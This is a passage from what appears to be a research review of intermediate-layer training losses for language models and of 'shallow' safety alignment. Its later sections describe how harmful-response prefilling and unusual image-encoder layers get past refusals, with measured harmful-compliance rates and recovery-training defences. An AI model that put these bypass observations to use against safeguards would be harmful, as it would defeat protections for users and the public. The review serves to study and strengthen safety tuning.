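$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{\partial L_b}{\partial \theta_k},$$

where $L_b$ is the loss at the top of that block. Ordinary deep supervision would add the gradients of all the losses further up. Local training is therefore the extreme case in which the lower layers learn from the nearest auxiliary loss and nothing else.

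The smaller models had about 125 million parameters in 12 layers and learned from 2.7 billion tokens of educational web text. The larger ones had 400 million parameters in 24 layers and learned from 7.5 billion tokens. Moon and colleagues tried three kinds of head. The first was a small feed-forward network, the second added a full transformer layer, and the third kept the second design but also made the first block predict the token after next. They discarded the heads after training and measured the whole model's loss on new text in nats per token, where lower is better. Normally trained models had losses of 2.771 at the smaller size and 2.418 at the larger. The table shows how much worse the locally trained models were.

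| Model | Blocks | Feed-forward head | Transformer head | Transformer head, first block also predicts the token after next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.017 |
| 125M | 4 | +0.132 | +0.078 | +0.074 |
| 400M | 2 | +0.041 | +0.032 | +0.027 |
| 400M | 4 | +0.112 | +0.075 | +0.062 |

For the smaller model, the largest gap is a rise in perplexity from 16.0 to 18.2, and the smallest is a rise to 16.2. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration once, except that two runs happened to have identical settings. Those two differed by about 0.0025 nats, so all of the gaps are real, but some of the differences between heads are close to the noise.

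The gap grew with the number of blocks for every kind of head. With four blocks, it was somewhat smaller in the larger model, which weakly suggests that scale might make intermediate losses less harmful. With two blocks, however, the gap was bigger in the larger model for two of the three heads.

The losses of the individual blocks are more informative than the totals. In the four-block models with ordinary next-token heads, the first block predicted the next token almost as well as the full stack did, and the blocks above it barely improved the prediction. Each block had become a complete next-token predictor and did little to prepare useful input for the next block. Moon and colleagues call this representation myopia. They note that this pattern doesn't prove that any particular information was lost, although information loss would produce it.

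The heads may account for some of the first block's success. In the smaller model, the transformer head uses more computation than the three-layer block beneath it, so the good predictions come from the block plus a substantial extra network. But the same pattern appeared with the lighter feed-forward head, and replacing it with the transformer head lowered all the curves without separating them.

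There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2020, for restricted classes of functions, that training layer by layer can't match joint training, because errors in the lower layers' features get corrected only when the higher layers train with them. Moon and colleagues report results consistent with this from an earlier experiment by Laskin and colleagues on transformers with six million parameters. Normal training reached a loss of 3.62, compared with 3.73 for two separate blocks and 3.66 for blocks that shared a layer with their neighbours, so even a limited connection between blocks seems to have helped.

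That is one reason not to treat 0.132 nats as the amount by which ordinary deep supervision worsens performance. When a researcher keeps the output loss on and gives the auxiliary loss a weight of 0.1, the lower layers still learn what the upper ones need. Moon and colleagues also trained from random weights, whereas preference tuning starts from a model whose layers already work together and usually changes them much less. The direction of the effect still carries over, because an auxiliary loss falls when a layer has the answer ready, but not when it holds information that only later layers could use.

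Moon and colleagues also tried adding the token after next as a prediction target. This helped at the first block but did harm when applied to all the auxiliary heads. In the larger four-block model, the gap was 0.075 without the extra target, 0.062 with it at the first block alone, and 0.086 with it at every auxiliary head. They suggest that the harder target makes the first block keep information that is useful further ahead, while the later blocks have too few layers left to benefit from it. As with the coarser labels in YOLOv7, whether supervision helps at a given depth can depend on the target.

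In a further test, a block had to pick out its own future hidden vectors from a set of distractors. It did so by encoding each token's position in the text, which is unrelated to meaning. Its auxiliary loss became very low, while the loss at the model's output stalled at about 7.25. When Moon and colleagues chose distractors from the same position and added next-token prediction to the block's loss, the block instead used clues about which document the text came from. The final gap was then 0.154 nats with only two blocks, larger than the gap with feed-forward heads and four blocks.

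A preference loss at a middle layer could teach the network similar shortcuts, such as encoding an answer's length or politeness. The output loss can also reward coincidental patterns, but a shallower part of the network may depend even more on cues that take little computation. This study didn't involve training on preferences, so this is an argument by analogy.

### Results with the output loss kept on

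Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimReg*, give a result closer to ordinary deep supervision, because the next-token loss still trained the whole model. Their extra loss acts on the vectors themselves, with no readout in between. It compares each position in a text with the others and pulls together the vectors of positions that share the same correct next token, while pushing the rest apart:

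$$L_i = \log \sum_{j \in N_i} \phi_{ij} - \log \sum_{j \in P_i} \phi_{ij}.$$

Here $P_i$ contains the positions with the same next token as position $i$ (including $i$ itself), $N_i$ contains all the others, and $\phi_{ij}$ grows with the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

Applied at the last layer, the SimReg loss sped up the training of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by nearly a third and raised its average score on nine benchmarks from 47.51% to 48.65%. When Sun and colleagues moved the loss to the intermediate layers of a model of about that size, the gain was negligible. They reason that a middle-layer vector blends information from many earlier tokens and isn't yet tied to a single next word, so sorting the vectors by next word, as SimReg does, has little use there. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, a 2022 survey, excludes extra losses at the final layer from its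 definition. By that definition, only the intermediate-layer version of SimReg counts as deep supervision.

The middle layers may have changed considerably even though the gain was negligible, because with no readout that could adapt to the extra loss, they could reduce it only by rearranging their vectors. The comparison between layers reports the model's training loss, which can't show how much the layers changed. The comparison does count against the idea that extra gradient in the middle of a modern language model always helps.

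The most striking gains come from looped or recurrent reasoning models, which reuse their layers to improve an answer. Deep supervision in these models usually means a loss after each round. A well-known example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small puzzle-solving network from 2025. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation in which supervision over several rounds raised the model's accuracy on abstract visual puzzles from 19% to 39%. But every round uses the same weights, so a loss on an early round also trains the network that produces the final answer, and trains it to improve on a draft. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a loss at layer 16 does not train layers 17 and above.

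## Preference and reward losses applied at intermediate layers

Kojima's 2024 experiment appears to be the only published one that applies a preference loss to a language model's middle layers while keeping the same loss at the output, and it is very small. Several larger experiments resemble it in some respects and help show what such a loss might do.

### DPO at layers 11 and 22

The experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model, and used UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with preferred and rejected responses. It trained the model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. If $K$ is the set of supervised layers, the loss is

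$$L = \gamma\, L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} L_{\text{DPO},k}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9,$$

where $L_{\text{DPO},k}$ is the DPO loss computed from a readout at layer $k$. A single supervised layer gets a weight of 0.1. Two supervised layers get 0.05 each, so adding a layer divides the intermediate loss without increasing its total weight.

Kojima compared models in pairs by having both answer 40 randomly chosen test prompts and asking GPT-4 which answer was better. The model with losses at layers 11 and 22 won 67.5% of the time against the starting model and 52.5% against a model trained with plain DPO.

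The second figure, which amounts to 21 wins on 40 prompts, is the relevant one for deep supervision. If the other 19 prompts were all losses, a fair coin would produce at least 21 wins 44% of the time. If four of them were ties, as in the comparison with the starting model, the score would be 21 to 15, and the probability would fall to about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from roughly 37% to 67%. With no ties, an evaluation would need about 3,100 prompts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52.5% from an even split.

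The evidence for a win over the starting model is much stronger, at 27 prompts to 9, but it is mainly evidence that DPO works. Kojima doesn't report how often plain DPO beats the starting model, so we can't tell what the intermediate losses added. The table converts the percentages for each choice of layers into numbers of prompts.

| Supervised layers | Wins over starting model | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
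|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 22 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 11 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 16 and 22 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 30 and 31 | 26 | 9 | 5 | 17 |

Kojima concludes that two layers work better than one, layers nearer the output work better than earlier ones, and spread-out layers work better than neighbouring ones near the top. None of these conclusions is secure. Adding layer 11 to layer 22 brought three more wins and three more losses, so the lead (wins minus losses) stayed at 18 prompts. Layer 22 had a lead of 18 and layer 16 a lead of 9, but the standard error on that nine-prompt gap would be about seven if the two comparisons were independent. Layers 11 and 22 beat layers 30 and 31 by a single prompt.

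That last comparison matters most for layer depth, because a loss at layer 30 lets the model use almost its whole stack to compute the preference and so can do little to make the preference appear early. If the extra losses helped at all, they helped about as much at layer 30 as at layers 11 and 22. This result fits optimisation or regularisation better than changed representation. Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about side branches in image classifiers.

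The abstract attributes both win rates to a model with a loss at layer 22 alone, but the results section attributes them to a model with losses at layers 11 and 22. The tables support the results section, because the model with a loss at layer 22 alone had a win rate of only 60% against the starting model. But the layer-by-layer analysis uses that layer-22 model, so the peak in preference at layer 22 and the 52.5% win rate come from different models.

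The peak at layer 22 is close to what the training guaranteed, because Kojima plotted each layer's DPO loss with its sign reversed, and training had reduced that same loss at layer 22. The plot averages over 30 test prompts, so the layer learned a ranking that carries over to new pairs. But the preference was weaker just above layer 22, so the next layers either partly undid it or moved the vector into a form that the readout decodes poorly.

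The preference at the output was stronger than in the plain DPO model, and Kojima takes this as the likely source of the improvement. The stronger preference could equally reflect a closer fit to the training pairs or better generalisation from the same fit. We would need the same plot for the training pairs to tell which. Kojima did not test persistence.

### Rewarding one layer before the whole model

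Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. Their method, Bottom-up Policy Optimization, builds on the standard algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a checker rewards the correct ones. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other answers less likely.

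In the first stage, Tan and colleagues apply this rule to a readout at a chosen layer $l$. For token $o_t$ of an answer to question $q$, training adjusts the ratio

$$\rho_t^{\,l} = \frac{\pi^{l}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi^{l}_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi^l$ is the probability from the layer's readout and $\pi^l_{\text{old}}$ is its value before the update. Once the ratio has moved 20% in the rewarded direction, that token stops contributing, which keeps each update small. The full model still writes the answers, so layer 6 learns from text that it could not have produced by itself. In the second stage, the reward applies to the output alone. The two losses are never active together, so this isn't strictly deep supervision, but the first stage does put a reward on a middle layer.

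Qwen3-4B averaged 55.08 on four mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO throughout, and 58.51 when layer 6 was trained for the first 30 of about 300 steps. The mean gain across three random seeds was 3.77 points, which, unlike Kojima's effect, is well above the noise. But the method fails if the first stage runs too long. With 50 steps of layer-6 training instead of 30, the final average was 42.11, lower than before any training, and with 70 it collapsed to 9.89, as mentioned earlier.

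The second stage failed to repair this damage. The reward rule may be enough to explain this apparent persistence. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. A model that almost never succeeds therefore learns very little from further training.

Tan and colleagues also varied the layer. The OctoThinker models in the table are derived from Llama, and the scores are averages over the same four benchmarks.

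| Model | GRPO only | Lowest layer tried | Middle choice | Highest layer tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | 55.08 | 58.51 (layer 6) | 57.98 (layer 26) | 58.34 (layer 35) |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 64.23 | 66.36 (layer 6) | 53.56 (layer 21) | 60.66 (layer 35) |
| OctoThinker-3B (28 layers) | 18.58 | 4.43 (layer 6) | 6.89 (layer 16) | 19.59 (layer 26) |
| OctoThinker-8B (32 layers) | 24.11 | 4.27 (layer 6) | 4.03 (layer 16) | 27.79 (layer 30) |

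They propose that the first stage rebuilds the model's reasoning from the bottom up, with layer 6 taking on features that normally appear in much later layers. The results for Qwen3-4B don't fit this well. Training layer 6, 26 or 35 first improved the average by 3.4, 2.9 and 3.3 points respectively. Only one layer sits above layer 35, so training layer 35 first can hardly rebuild the model's reasoning from the bottom up.

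A control experiment in their appendix supports the same conclusion. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the ordinary output reward throughout, but gave the layers above the chosen one a tenth of the usual learning rate. The average reached 58.12. Slowing the upper layers, with no intermediate loss, thus produced 3.04 of the 3.43 points gained. The remaining 0.39 points are less than the standard deviation between seeds on one of the four benchmarks, which is 0.63 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that changing the learning rates is not enough to match their method. That conclusion is better supported for OctoThinker-3B, where the same control scored 17.95, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

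So for Qwen3-4B, the evidence favours optimisation. The first stage plausibly helps by making the model's answers more varied. Tan and colleagues found that output probabilities were more spread out early in training, and a model that tries more kinds of answer will find more that earn a reward. This variety would help whichever layer it came from. It would also explain why the two OctoThinker models gained most when allowed many attempts. With 256 tries at each problem, they solved 7.5 and 7.9 percentage points more than after GRPO alone.

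The optimisation reading predicts that ordinary GRPO would catch up if trained for longer, but none of the comparisons tests this. The improvement also carried over to seven other benchmarks in mathematics, science, general reasoning and programming, where Qwen3-4B's average rose from 58.79 to 60.62 and Qwen3-8B's from 63.86 to 64.48. A regulariser should improve performance away from the training task, although a model that had simply trained better might also improve there.

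In the other three models the choice of layer mattered a great deal, mostly because a bad choice did harm. Qwen3-8B lost nearly 11 points when the reward was applied at layer 21 first. Starting at layers 6 and 16 left both OctoThinker models only slightly above their averages before training, 1.68 and 3.75. These failures support the view that the early reward changes the model's representations, because it must have altered something that the layers above relied on. But in these cases the change was harmful, and the layers that helped the OctoThinker models were two layers from the top. Tan and colleagues did not test whether Qwen3-4B's improvement depends on layer 6's new resemblance to the final layers.

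Their rule for choosing the layer in advance selects the last one whose feed-forward part increases the entropy of the readout, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. In Qwen3-4B, the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 6 increase entropy, those of layers 7 to 26 leave it about the same, and those of the last ten reduce it, so the rule selects layer 6. The selected layer gave the best results of the three tried in every model, though by less than 0.2 points on Qwen3-4B. If the rule holds up, the right place for an intermediate loss depends on the model family, and a layer that suits Qwen may ruin a Llama model of similar size.

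All these rewards were for correct answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check. A reward for acceptable behaviour would have to come from human judgements or a model trained on them, so a network could more easily increase its reward through shortcuts such as longer or more polite answers.

### Features from other layers of an image encoder

A reward for safe behaviour does appear in work on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projection network converts them into the language model's format, and the language model reads them together with the written question. The vectors normally come from the encoder's last or second-to-last layer, but every layer produces vectors of the same size.

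In *Unfair Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) gave the language model image vectors from earlier encoder layers instead of the usual one. The model then complied more often with harmful written requests, even though the pictures were harmless. They attribute this to safety tuning, which had covered only vectors from the usual layer and left the others unfamiliar to the model.

In *Layer-wise Alignment* (2025), the same group tried to fix this with a method they call layer-wise PPO. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises a model's reward in small steps. If $e_l$ is the encoder's output at layer $l$, $P$ the projection and $x$ the written request, the language model generates its response from

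$$y \sim \pi_\phi\big(\,\cdot \mid P(e_l),\, x\big)$$

instead of from the default layer's vectors. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the finished response, and training changes only $\phi$, the language model's weights. The encoder stays frozen.

Despite its name, the method applies its reward to the language model's final output, not to an intermediate layer. The layers in the name belong to the encoder, which is not trained. The language model's middle layers receive only the gradient propagated back from the final output. The method trains the model to refuse on a wider range of inputs, so it has more in common with adding varied training examples than with deep supervision.

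The training considerably reduced harmful responses. The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's responses that Llama Guard, an automated classifier, flagged as unsafe before and after training. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model with a 24-layer encoder.

| Test set | Encoder layers 1–8 | Layers 9–16 | Layers 17–24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 custom combinations of request and picture | 75.4 → 45.2 | 70.0 → 47.5 | 48.5 → 21.3 | 64.6 → 38.0 |
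| Red-team queries kept out of training | 53.8 → 18.4 | 49.3 → 9.6 | 48.6 → 3.5 | 50.6 → 10.5 |
| Standard harmful requests with everyday photos | 83.3 → 67.9 | 53.5 → 37.8 | 51.2 → 21.6 | 62.7 → 42.4 |

The model achieved this while still answering harmless requests. It refused 4.0% of those that sounded dangerous, down from 4.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures went from 48.7% to 48.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same harmful queries helped less, lowering the average on the custom set only to 55.1%.

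Three volunteer raters confirmed the fall in harmful responses, from 50.2% to 16.7% on the custom set, but not the pattern across layers. Before training, Llama Guard flagged responses from the earliest encoder layers most often, whereas the volunteers judged those the least harmful (29.5%) and those from late layers the most harmful (66.0%). Bachu and colleagues acknowledge that the earliest layers sometimes produce incoherent text, which an automated classifier may mistake for harmful content.

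If a model had learned a broader lesson about safety, training with one encoder layer's vectors would also help with another's. Bachu and colleagues leave testing this to later work. Their method trains for one layer at a time, and their improvement guarantee covers only that layer, so the averages in the table do not show that a single model became safer with vectors from every layer. Bachu and colleagues also did not run ordinary PPO on the default vectors, which would show how much of the improvement any extra safety training would have produced.

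Results for Llama 3.2 give an indirect hint about whether safety tuning on one layer's vectors transfers to other layers. Its safety tuning had covered images as well as text, whereas only the language part of LLaVA-1.5 had been safety-tuned. In the 2024 tests, Llama 3.2 gave harmful responses 1.3% of the time with vectors from late encoder layers, 0.4% with vectors from middle layers and 13.7% with vectors from early layers. The rate was 58% at the worst early layer. If its developers tuned it only on the default layer's vectors, as is usual, the effect carried over to the middle layers but not to the early ones.

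### Choosing which layers learn

Another way to target particular layers is to keep the loss at the output but restrict which weights it can change. Zhang and Dong (2025) did this with DPO in *Hierarchical Alignment*. They divided Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-7B into lower, middle and upper thirds and trained LoRA weights in the attention modules of one third at a time, freezing the rest of the network.

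Zhang and Dong expected the lower third of the layers to specialise in grammar, the middle third in logic and the top third in factual accuracy and reasoning. They used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to compare about 1,000 pairs of responses. The table gives each version's share of wins minus its share of losses against DPO on all layers.

| Third that DPO could change | Grammar and fluency | Coherence and logic | Factual accuracy |
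|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Upper | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Zhang and Dong interpret these results as evidence that layers specialise, because training the lower third improved grammar and little else. But training the middle third had the same effect, and training the upper third gave the best results on every measure, including grammar. A simpler explanation is that changing fewer weights helps, in which case restricting training to a third of the layers would act as a regulariser. Testing this would require training all layers with a third as many added weights in each, which they did not do.

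The grammar margins are also suspiciously large for models that were already fluent. DPO on all layers beat the original chat models on grammar by 0.62, and DPO on any single third of the layers beat DPO on all layers by at least another 0.52. A judge that preferred whichever response came first could produce the same scores, and Zhang and Dong do not mention swapping the order.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a single layer can match training the whole model, and that the improvements concentrate in particular middle layers. This experiment also varies which weights are trained while keeping the loss at the output. Still, if the reward at the output can train a middle layer this effectively, that layer doesn't need its own loss to learn, which weakens one argument for intermediate losses. To be worth adding,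 an intermediate loss would have to change what the layer learns.

### A target that belongs to the middle layer

Kojima's loss trains layer 22 towards the same ranking as the output. *Enhancing Non-English Capabilities of English-Centric Large Language Models* (Huo, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead gives intermediate layers targets that differ from the output's. Its method, deep supervision fine-tuning, is the best example of supervision that specifies what a layer should represent, although it does not involve preferences.

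It builds on earlier findings about models trained mostly on English. Given a question in Chinese, such a model seems to convert it into something like English in its lower layers, work out the answer there in its middle layers, and turn the result back into Chinese near the top. Huo and colleagues train each stage to do its part. For a Chinese question $x^{\text{zh}}$ with answer $y^{\text{zh}}$, and their English translations $x^{\text{en}}$ and $y^{\text{en}}$, the loss is

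$$L = -\log P_{\text{out}}(y^{\text{zh}} \mid x^{\text{zh}}) - \log P_i(x^{\text{en}} \mid x^{\text{zh}}) - \log P_j(y^{\text{en}} \mid x^{\text{zh}}).$$

$P_i$ and $P_j$ come from applying the model's output matrix at an early layer $i$ and a middle layer $j$. The early layer is trained to produce the question in English, the middle layer to produce the answer in English, and the output layer to produce the answer in Chinese. All three terms have equal weight, so the intermediate losses are weighted far more heavily here than in Kojima's experiment.

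A looser version uses no readout for the intermediate losses. The researchers also run the English question through the model and reward the Chinese question's vector for pointing in the same direction as the English one:

$$L_i = 1 - \cos\big(h_i^{\text{en}},\, h_i^{\text{zh}}\big).$$

For the middle layer, the comparison is with the English question's vector at the top of the stack.

Huo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on instructions translated into Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. Across four question-answering benchmarks in the three languages, ordinary fine-tuning on these translations scored 28.5 on average, and the readout version scored about 2.3 points higher. Supervising the middle layer helped more than supervising the early one. With the strict early loss, scores fell slightly on two of eight Chinese benchmarks, and they suggest that strong supervision at such an early layer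 may damage the model's existing abilities.

The effect of placement fits the three stages. The middle-layer loss was tested at every fifth layer from 5 to 30 and worked best at layer 15 of 32. The strict version did worse at later layers, presumably because they had begun turning the answer back into Chinese while the loss still pushed them towards English. The looser version held up better there. If the extra loss were only a general regulariser, its benefit should depend much less on whether the target suits the layer.

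The strongest sign of an internal change is a failure in translation between English and Chinese, which Huo and colleagues tested although their losses did not target it. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Training | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| Early layer must give the question in English | 36.8 | 64.1 |
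| Middle layer must give the answer in English | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| Early layer, vectors only | 75.6 | 82.6 |
| Middle layer, vectors only | 74.5 | 84.0 |

Training an intermediate layer to produce English text badly damaged the model's translation into Chinese, even though the output loss rewarded Chinese text throughout. If the intermediate loss had only smoothed training towards the same solution, it would be unlikely to cause this much damage. The network must have changed how it computes its answers, in a way that later layers could not fully correct. The researchers also plotted sentence vectors before and after training and found that the English and Chinese ones had moved closer together. They did not test whether the gains in question answering depend on this shift.

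A preference loss built on the same plan would train the middle layer to represent something the answer depends on, such as a judgement of whether the request is dangerous, and leave the wording to the layers above. This would fit the division of labour between layers better than training layer 22 to rank finished responses. It could also damage abilities that nobody thought to test, as the strict losses did with translation. The vector-based losses improved translation in both directions, so how tightly the loss constrains the layer may matter as much as what it trains the layer to represent.

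## How far into a response safety tuning reaches

Moving a preference loss to a middle layer changes where in the network training acts. Training can also affect some parts of a response more than others, and ordinary safety tuning mostly changes the beginning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They acknowledge that others had noticed similar differences between early and late tokens, but most later work on token depth starts from their measurement.

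### Comparing a tuned model with its base

The measurement uses a base model, which has had only pretraining, and the chat model that its developers made from it by further training. Both read a harmful request $x$ and the first $t-1$ tokens of a harmful answer $y$, and each gives its probabilities for token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

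where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. To get a sense of scale, count only whether the next token begins a refusal. If the base model gives that a probability of 5% and the tuned model 96%, the divergence is about 2.7. A shift from 50% to 60% gives only 0.02.

Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from a safety benchmark, using a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They then compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions on these answers. In both pairs, the two models diverged much more over the first few tokens than over later ones.

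The openings of the refusals help explain this. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. When the researchers started the base models' answers with such an opening, those models mostly refused too. The table shows how often the base models' answers were harmful.

| Base model | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
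|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, from which a model learns to continue a refusal once it has started, so safety tuning only has to teach it the first words. The weakness is that if a response opens without refusing, the model is unlikely to refuse later.

A falling divergence is not conclusive by itself. The next word usually becomes easier to predict as a passage goes on, so some decline would probably appear between any two related models. The divergence also includes every kind of change, whether or not it relates to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined which tokens a base model still favoured more than its tuned version did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words.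 The text the models go on to write is therefore better evidence than the divergence alone.

### How well the finding has held up

The finding has held up well on ordinary chat models. Bach and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of a harmful answer to about 0.5 later. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured behaviour instead, on models that included Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. These models refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but fewer than 10% once the response contained 25 harmful tokens. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, fell more slowly, but was below 25% at 100 tokens. The researchers counted a refusal only if a phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a model that switched to harmless text without such a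 phrase would have counted as a failure.

The pattern may be particular to refusals. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes a method that steers a base model only at tokens where its next-word probabilities are very spread out. On harmful requests these tokens cluster near the start of the response, but on ordinary requests they occur more evenly throughout it. Whether an answer is clear or well organised depends on more than its first few words, so results about refusal may not carry over to preferences for those qualities. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and does not establish that tuning affects only style.

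*SAVeR²* (2026) reports an exception to this pattern in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Its safety method produces high divergence from the base model throughout the response on harmful requests and very low divergence on general requests. But the later tokens may not affect the outcome, even if they differ from what the base model would write. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B. A simple classifier using the final layer's vector at the first thinking token predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse (it scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the thinking. Nobody has yet measured both the divergence and how early the outcome can be predicted on the same model.

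Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, deliberately moved the decision to comply or refuse. They trained chat models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision, and only then the reply. The divergence that training caused was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The tuning still acted on a short stretch of text, and the format determined where that stretch was.

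### Why training stops at the opening

The DPO loss depends on a response only through its total log-probability. Suppose a rejected answer has 200 tokens. Training can make each token about 10% less likely, or it can make the first one about 500 million times less likely and leave the other 199 unchanged. Either change lowers the total log-probability by 20 and, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response unchanged, reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.127. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the first harmful token has probability 0 and every token after it has probability 1. The model then never produces the harmful answer from the start, but it is certain to complete the answer if the first token is supplied.

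The loss permits a shallow solution, but that doesn't explain why training produces one. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the data. People who write example answers do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what it would write next. This explanation is weaker for DPO, whose rejected responses contain harmful text from beginning to end.

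In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also covers DPO. A language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. It tends to continue a text the way the text began, which they call autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives every next token of the training responses a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

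A token's gradient is proportional to the gap between its predicted probability and 1. If the base model starts a refusal with probability 0.05, the gap at the first token is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfil your", the next word might have a probability of 0.99, which leaves a gap of 0.01. Training on late refusal tokens therefore changes the model very little. Late tokens in a rejected answer also have little effect at first, because a near-certain token gives little gradient for lowering its probability.

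They define an alignment as shallow when two conditions hold:

- over the first few positions, the tuned model's probabilities closely match the training data;
- beyond some later position, they remain within a small distance of the base model's.

Their main theorem concerns the second condition. If the base model is consistent in the idealised sense, and supervised fine-tuning or DPO takes sufficiently small steps, the late probabilities stay close to the base model's throughout training. Each step weakens the consistency a little, but not enough for the late tokens to start contributing much.

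The theorem proves only part of the pattern. Its limit on step size also caps how far the weights can move in total, and it assumes that the model learns the opening within that distance. The idealised assumption is also far from what Lyu and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but then levelled off at around 0.5. They reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do. But with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound in their proof is too loose to rule anything out. The account explains why the model should learn less at late tokens than at early ones, but it doesn't predict how much less.

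Bach and colleagues argue that position itself weakens the gradient, because later tokens depend on longer stretches of context. If so, the model should be slow to learn a late token that it does not expect, whereas it should learn that token quickly if the problem is predictability.

### What lengthens the reach

Qi and colleagues' remedy comes close to testing this. Their safety recovery examples consist of a harmful request, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$ that breaks in mid-sentence. Training minimises

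$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

with $k = 0$ half of the time and otherwise drawn evenly from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. The divergence from the base model rose well into the harmful answers, and the model went on to produce harmful text far less often.

| Harmful tokens already in the response | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
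|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations before recovery training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Harmful continuations after recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Usefulness fell only slightly, with the win rate against a standard reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. A few hundred examples were enough to teach refusal far into a response, which suggests that the reach of safety tuning depends more on how predictable the text is than on its position. A refusal in the middle of harmful instructions is very improbable, so it produces a large gradient wherever it occurs.

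The lesson carries over only partly to longer responses. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of training after 500 harmful tokens. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, whereas the ordinary chat version almost never did. Lyu and colleagues found that recovery training protected less well when a response turned harmful after a long stretch of refusal. With 50 harmful tokens in the response, the trained model continued harmfully in 9.0% of cases when those tokens came at the start and 22.3% when they came later. Their own method, which trains the model to recover throughout the response, reduced the second figure to 3.4%. Counting tokens from the start is therefore a slightly crude way to describe what a model has learned, since what matters is whether it can stop responding harmfully once it has started.

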